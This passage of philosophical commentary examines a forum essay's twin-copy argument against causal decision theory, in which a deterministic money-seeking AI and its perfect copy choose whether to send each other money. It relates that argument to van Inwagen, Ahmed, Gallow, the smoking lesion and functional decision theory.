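The simplest such case involves a copy of the program. An essay on an online forum describes a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy, moves it far away, and gives both systems identical inputs. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. Neither can affect the other's choice, so under CDT each should take the $1,000. If one twin is 99 per cent confident that the other will take the $1,000, its expected payoff is $10,000 from sending and $11,000 from taking.

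The essay calls this crazy because the twins will certainly do the same thing, so either both get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000. CDT's figures come partly from cases where one twin sends the money and the other keeps it, which is as impossible as Alice winning her 10.

He describes the relationship as *control* without causation. If one twin wants some words to appear on the other's whiteboard, it can write them on its own whiteboard. He thinks this control extends to the past. Suppose someone copied the system on Monday and it chooses on Friday whether to send the money. Its code and its Monday state already fixed the result. By choosing to send the money, it makes it the case that its Monday state was always going to lead to sending, without changing that state.

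This reverses van Inwagen's argument. Van Inwagen infers that nobody is free to act differently, because nobody has a choice about the past and the laws. The essay assumes that the twin is free to choose, and infers that, in the sense relevant to decisions, it also has a choice about the past or the laws. Ahmed similarly says in his book that a decision is less like a fork in a road than like a choice between roads that were always separate.

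A causal decision theorist can answer, as Gallow would, that the twin controls only what it should believe about the other one. But the twin's case against CDT doesn't depend on calling the relationship control. Among the outcomes that can occur, the twin gets $999,000 more by sending the money than by keeping it, and it knows this before it chooses. The author thinks that small copying errors or a little randomness wouldn't change the advice if the correlation stayed strong. That goes beyond this argument, because all four combinations could then occur, and the causal decision theorist could again say that keeping the money is better whatever the other twin does.

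Susan has much less control over her lesion, even in this sense, because people with the lesion sometimes abstain and the lesion doesn't run a copy of her reasoning. But the argument about Monday applies to any past state that determines the choice, whether or not it involves copying. If the lesion guaranteed smoking, Susan would control it too, and she should abstain. Someone who accepts the argument for the twins but wants Susan to smoke in that case has to explain why sharing a computation matters when sharing a deterministic past does not. FDT makes this distinction, provided that its diagram holds the lesion fixed.
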